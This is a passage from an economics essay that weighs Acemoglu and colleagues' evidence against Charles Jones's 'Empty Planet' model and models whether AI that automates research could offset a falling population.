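Smith calls the study an important contribution but doubts that birth rates caused the differences in growth. His main objection is that the country result falls from 23 log points to 4, with a standard error of 12, after controlling for education, urbanisation and region. An alternative method using two 25-year periods still gives 11, but that is borderline. When the factors researchers can measure explain so much of a result, factors they haven't measured may explain the rest. Smith's example is institutions, which Acemoglu has long presented as a main cause of prosperity. By the study's estimate, America's lower birth rate in 1950 accounts for 74 percent of the gap between American and Mexican growth after 1970.

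Smith finds the wage result for US commuting zones more robust, but thinks migration could explain it. Talented people and knowledge industries moved to cities like Boston and San Francisco after 1970, and those places already had low birth rates. Adjusting wages for education doesn't capture every difference in skill. A robot invented in Boston can also be used in Gary, Indiana, so firms needn't develop a technology in the place that is short of workers.

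Acemoglu and colleagues reran two of the earlier studies that found ageing slows growth. One compared US states, and its result nearly disappeared when they removed controls for each state's mix of industries. The other, by Fumio Hayashi, found that ageing slowed growth in countries that already had low fertility. That result disappeared when they related growth to the change in the ratio of older to younger people rather than to its level. In the same countries, lower birth rates still went with higher income per worker. The earlier studies therefore don't refute Acemoglu and colleagues, but the reruns also show how much results in this field depend on the choice of method.

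### Whether this refutes Jones

Acemoglu and colleagues say their findings are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. The findings are a fair challenge to any model in which each country depends on its own people for ideas. But in Jones's model countries share ideas, so a slowdown in new ideas would reduce growth in countries with high and low birth rates alike. Comparisons between countries, or between parts of the United States, would miss this shared effect because they measure only differences between places.

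The effect Jones predicts is also small over a few decades. In the DICE study, the stable population is 17 percent larger than the shrinking one by 2100, but only about 3 percent more productive. An effect that small would be very hard to detect next to the differences that Acemoglu and colleagues report.

Their data also come from decades in which world population more than doubled, so most of the variation is between faster and slower growth, with little sustained decline. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, says that nothing in the data resembles the ultra-low fertility of some countries today. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that future declines may be too rapid for their results to be a reliable guide.

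The study counts against the claim that fewer births *must* make people poorer within a few decades. Even if Smith is right that the benefits are overstated, the study found no sign of the large losses many economists expected. But machines that replace young workers in factories and offices do not remove Jones's ceiling. To remove it, technology would have to keep the supply of new ideas growing as the population falls.

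## Whether AI can replace the missing researchers

In the conclusion of his 2022 paper, Jones wrote that automation and AI might improve the search for ideas enough to keep living standards growing while the population declines. His equations exclude this possibility only because people are the sole input to the idea production function.

At a webinar around 2020, Charles Jones presented the Empty Planet alongside a paper that points to the opposite conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and the Northwestern economist Benjamin Jones, studies what happens when machines take over the making of goods, the search for ideas, or both. GovAI's transcript, *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, ends with Charles Jones asking whether the AI revolution will come soon enough to avoid the Empty Planet.

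Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics doubted that AI could replace the missing researchers, because improving it still took more and more human researchers. She gave the now dated example of a program that easily recognised Zumba dancing in videos but had a precision below 10 percent for drinking coffee. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, pointed out that the ceiling disappears if machines can multiply and do the research. He suggested that perhaps all that matters then is getting past "the AI threshold". Slightly more research funding or slightly higher fertility could help achieve this, even if neither stopped the population from falling.

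### Four ways to combine people and machines

To include machines in Jones's model, we can replace the number of people, N, with effective research input, R, the combined contribution of people and machines:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

The earlier results still hold when R replaces N. If R falls steadily, income can't rise above a fixed limit, and if R grows steadily, income grows at γ times the growth rate of R. With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, γ is 0.375, so R must grow by about 2.7 percent a year for income to grow by 1 percent a year.

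The path of R depends on how machines, M, combine with people. The four illustrative cases below build on published models and assume that the population falls 1 percent a year.

Suppose a machine can do everything a researcher does. Then R = N + M, where M is the number of researchers whose work the machines equal. If machines start at 1 percent of the human total and grow 10 percent a year, R falls by about 12 percent over the first 21 years, because there are still too few machines to make up for the lost people. R returns to its starting level after 34 years. Machines outnumber people after 42 years, and from then on the population decline has little effect on R.

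Machines may be only partial substitutes. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas form, R = M^a × N^(1−a), where a is the machines' share in research. One percent more machines adds a percent to R, and one percent fewer people removes 1 − a percent. If machines grow at a rate m, R grows as long as

a × m > (1 − a) × η.

Fast enough growth in machines can therefore always make up for the lost people, but if a is small, that growth has to be very fast.

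In the weak-links case it can't. Weak links are tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good the rest of the shuttle was. In research, cheap computation doesn't help much if nobody can run the experiment. Economists express this with an elasticity of substitution below one, which means that no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another. If people do a share s of the tasks, machines do the rest, and the elasticity is one half, then

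1/R = s²/N + (1 − s)²/M.

As machines become abundant, the last term disappears and R = N/s². At s = 5 percent, R is 400 times N. A factor of 20 comes from having everyone work on the few tasks that remain, and another 20 from removing the other bottlenecks.

But if s stays at 5 percent, R again falls 1 percent a year and the Empty Planet result returns, though income levels off much higher. If R jumped 400-fold today, when ideas are growing at 1 percent a year, the ceiling would rise from 1.9 to about 15 times today's income. To remove the ceiling altogether, people's share of the tasks has to keep falling at a rate greater than half of η.

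If machines do all the research, R = M, and N drops out of the idea production function. But if building the machines still takes people, total output eventually shrinks with the workforce, and so does the number of machines the economy can afford. The ceiling can then return, even though people no longer do research, unless machines keep getting cheaper or better at it.

According to Benjamin Jones, fully automated research can lead to infinite growth in finite time if past ideas make new ones easier to find. In his model, the number of new ideas depends on A^φ, where A is the stock of past ideas. The condition is met if φ (phi) is above zero, which is the same as β = 1 − φ being below 1. Estimates of β range from 2 to 3, so φ is between −2 and −1. He compared research to fishing in a pond that may be running out of big fish, where better fishermen make little difference.

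Growth can accelerate even with a β of 3 if machines also make all the goods, including more machines. Output is then A × M. If a fixed share of output goes into new machines, their growth rate rises with A. More machines find more ideas, which raises A and makes the machines multiply faster. This process slows as ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't stop. Limits on energy, land or materials would eventually stop it.

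| How people and machines combine | R keeps growing if | Income grows 1% a year if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, once machines dominate | machines keep multiplying | machines grow 2.7% a year |
| Cobb-Douglas, machine share one half | machines grow more than 1% a year | machines grow 6.3% a year |
| Cobb-Douglas, machine share one quarter | machines grow more than 3% a year | machines grow 13.7% a year |
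| Weak links, people's share of tasks fixed | never, once machines are abundant | never in the long run |
| Weak links, people's share of tasks falling | the share falls more than 0.5% a year | the share falls 1.8% a year |
| Full automation of research | machines keep multiplying | machines grow 2.7% a year |

### Which case fits the history of automation

The best measurements come from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which studies automation in the American economy since 1950. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one over time, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

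In the simplest Cobb-Douglas model, where every task has an equal share of income, the share going to the owners of machines should have risen just as much. It rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Weak links would produce this result, because as a task becomes cheap, people spend less of their income on it and more on whatever is still scarce.

Judging by the same figures, automation may already be fast enough to offset depopulation. People's share of the tasks fell from 67 to 19 percent, or about 1.7 percent a year. If people's share of research tasks fell at that rate and machines were abundant, R would grow by about 2.4 percent a year in a population falling by 1 percent, and income would grow by 0.9 percent. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, income would still grow by about 0.3 percent. But the figures cover the whole private business sector, and research may be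 harder to automate than farming or bookkeeping.

Automation also needs new ideas, so it could itself slow down as the population shrinks. Jones and Tonetti build this feedback into a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In their baseline, people's share of tasks approaches zero but never gets there. Income per person then eventually grows at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

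where n is population growth and Φ (capital phi, a different parameter from φ) measures the strength of the feedback. This holds if Φ is below 1. If it is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population.

Their estimates fall on both sides of that line. If AI continues the historical pattern, Φ is 0.95, and growth still depends on population growth. They assume the population grows 1 percent a year, in which case income growth would climb very slowly to 19 percent. With a shrinking population, the formula gives no positive growth rate, so the Empty Planet result would hold even if almost every task were automated. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ would be about 2, and incomes would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always required people. By then, a population falling 1 percent a year would have shrunk by only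 a third, which would probably delay the explosion rather than prevent it.

### How fast growth might accelerate

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that AI could well raise American growth above its long-run 2 percent a year, but only gradually. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrations, in which AI takes over all cognitive work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent.

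In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on historical patterns, incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth stayed at its present rate. Whether some tasks will always need people makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, so it could take most of a century before we can tell from economic data. Growth is much faster in the simulation based on the computer industry, and Jones put it at 13 percent by 2040 in a May 2026 talk.

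Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then. The blog's author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human. Energy might still limit growth, for example. This is a good objection, and it matters even more for depopulation than for the growth rate, because a shortage of energy may slow growth, but a shrinking population would not be the cause.

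Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the model. Its single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers that could add to the labour force, and no way for AI to improve AI specifically. Coey thinks AI might also change λ and φ by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose what to try next. That would bring Benjamin Jones's condition closer to being met, although φ would have to rise a long way from −2. Coey hasn't built a model with these changes, so we don't know how much faster its economy would grow.

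Faster progress in AI wouldn't settle this disagreement by itself. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

### What AI now does in research

The cost of using AI for research is falling much faster than the number of human researchers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year would take more than 250 years to fall 13-fold. Even a research budget that shrank at the same rate as the population could buy nearly 13 times as much AI of the same ability each year as it did the year before.

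This removes the worry about who will pay for the machines, at least while prices keep falling so fast, but weak links remain. Computing prices also collapsed over the past fifty years, and growth stayed at about 2 percent.

AI can now do some of the steps in finding new ideas without a human. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems in mathematics, but objected that the real goal is understanding. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came out in November 2026. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

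Mathematicians can check a proof, and programmers can run code. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers like these and on open-ended ones. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Developing a medicine involves both kinds of task. AI can propose a molecule, but somebody has to decide which disease to work on, and patients have to take part in trials. These slower steps are weak links that limit how much the faster ones can achieve.

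The weak-links case with a falling human share fits present research best. Benjamin Jones described this case at the webinar, with machines gradually taking over more of the many tasks that make up research and each remaining researcher achieving more. He saw it as a possible way past the Empty Planet that needs no singularity. It does require automation to continue. The ceiling would return if a core of tasks permanently required humans, but the evidence doesn't identify any research task that machines can never do.

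### Decades against centuries

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

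These forecasts differ by a decade, which is short compared with the time depopulation takes. Even 2040 comes before world population starts to fall, whether the peak is in 2056 or 2084. Jones's trap takes about 240 years to close, so even if Erdil's date is a century too early, full automation would still arrive more than a hundred years before then. Income growth would slow sooner, because the economy in the semi-endogenous model gets halfway to its ceiling within roughly 50 to 130 years. But even if Erdil's date is several decades too early, full automation would still arrive before most of that slowdown.

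This also weakens one argument for subsidising births. In Jones's model, a social planner would choose more children than parents do only because of the ideas those children will have. If machines supplied the ideas, most of that difference would disappear, and so would the ideas-based argument for a subsidy. The argument still holds if research keeps depending on a core of tasks that people must do. Even then, a child born in 2027 won't turn 25 until 2052, so funding research would help more than raising fertility in getting past Trammell's AI threshold.

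### What people would still provide

Spears draws nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. He told Pethokoukis on the podcast *Faster, Please!* that many past technologies complemented human work rather than replacing it. If AI makes each scientist more productive, losing a scientist means losing more research.

The formulas partly support him. AI can increase the absolute loss from depopulation, but it doesn't increase the proportional loss in any of the three cases. With weak links and s at 5 percent, each researcher contributes 400 times as much as without machines, so each missing person is a much greater loss. But a population 1 percent smaller still reduces R by 1 percent, the same as without AI. The reduction is smaller in the Cobb-Douglas case, and almost zero with perfect substitutes once machines dominate.

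Spears's other arguments don't depend on who does the research. People also matter as customers who share fixed costs. AI wouldn't add customers, but it could lower those costs. If it cut the cost of developing a drug to a tenth, a world with a tenth as many people could afford the drug at the same price per patient.

An ageing population also needs care. At 1.6 children per woman, there are about 125 people in the parents' generation for every 100 in the children's, before counting deaths. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor concedes that machines might not take over dementia care, but says economic growth doesn't require it. Even if growth doesn't require it, a smaller generation of adults would still have to look after a larger generation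 of parents.

If machines found every idea the missing people would have had, they could make the remaining people just as rich. But the missing people would not be alive to enjoy that wealth, and Spears values their lives apart from anything they would have produced.
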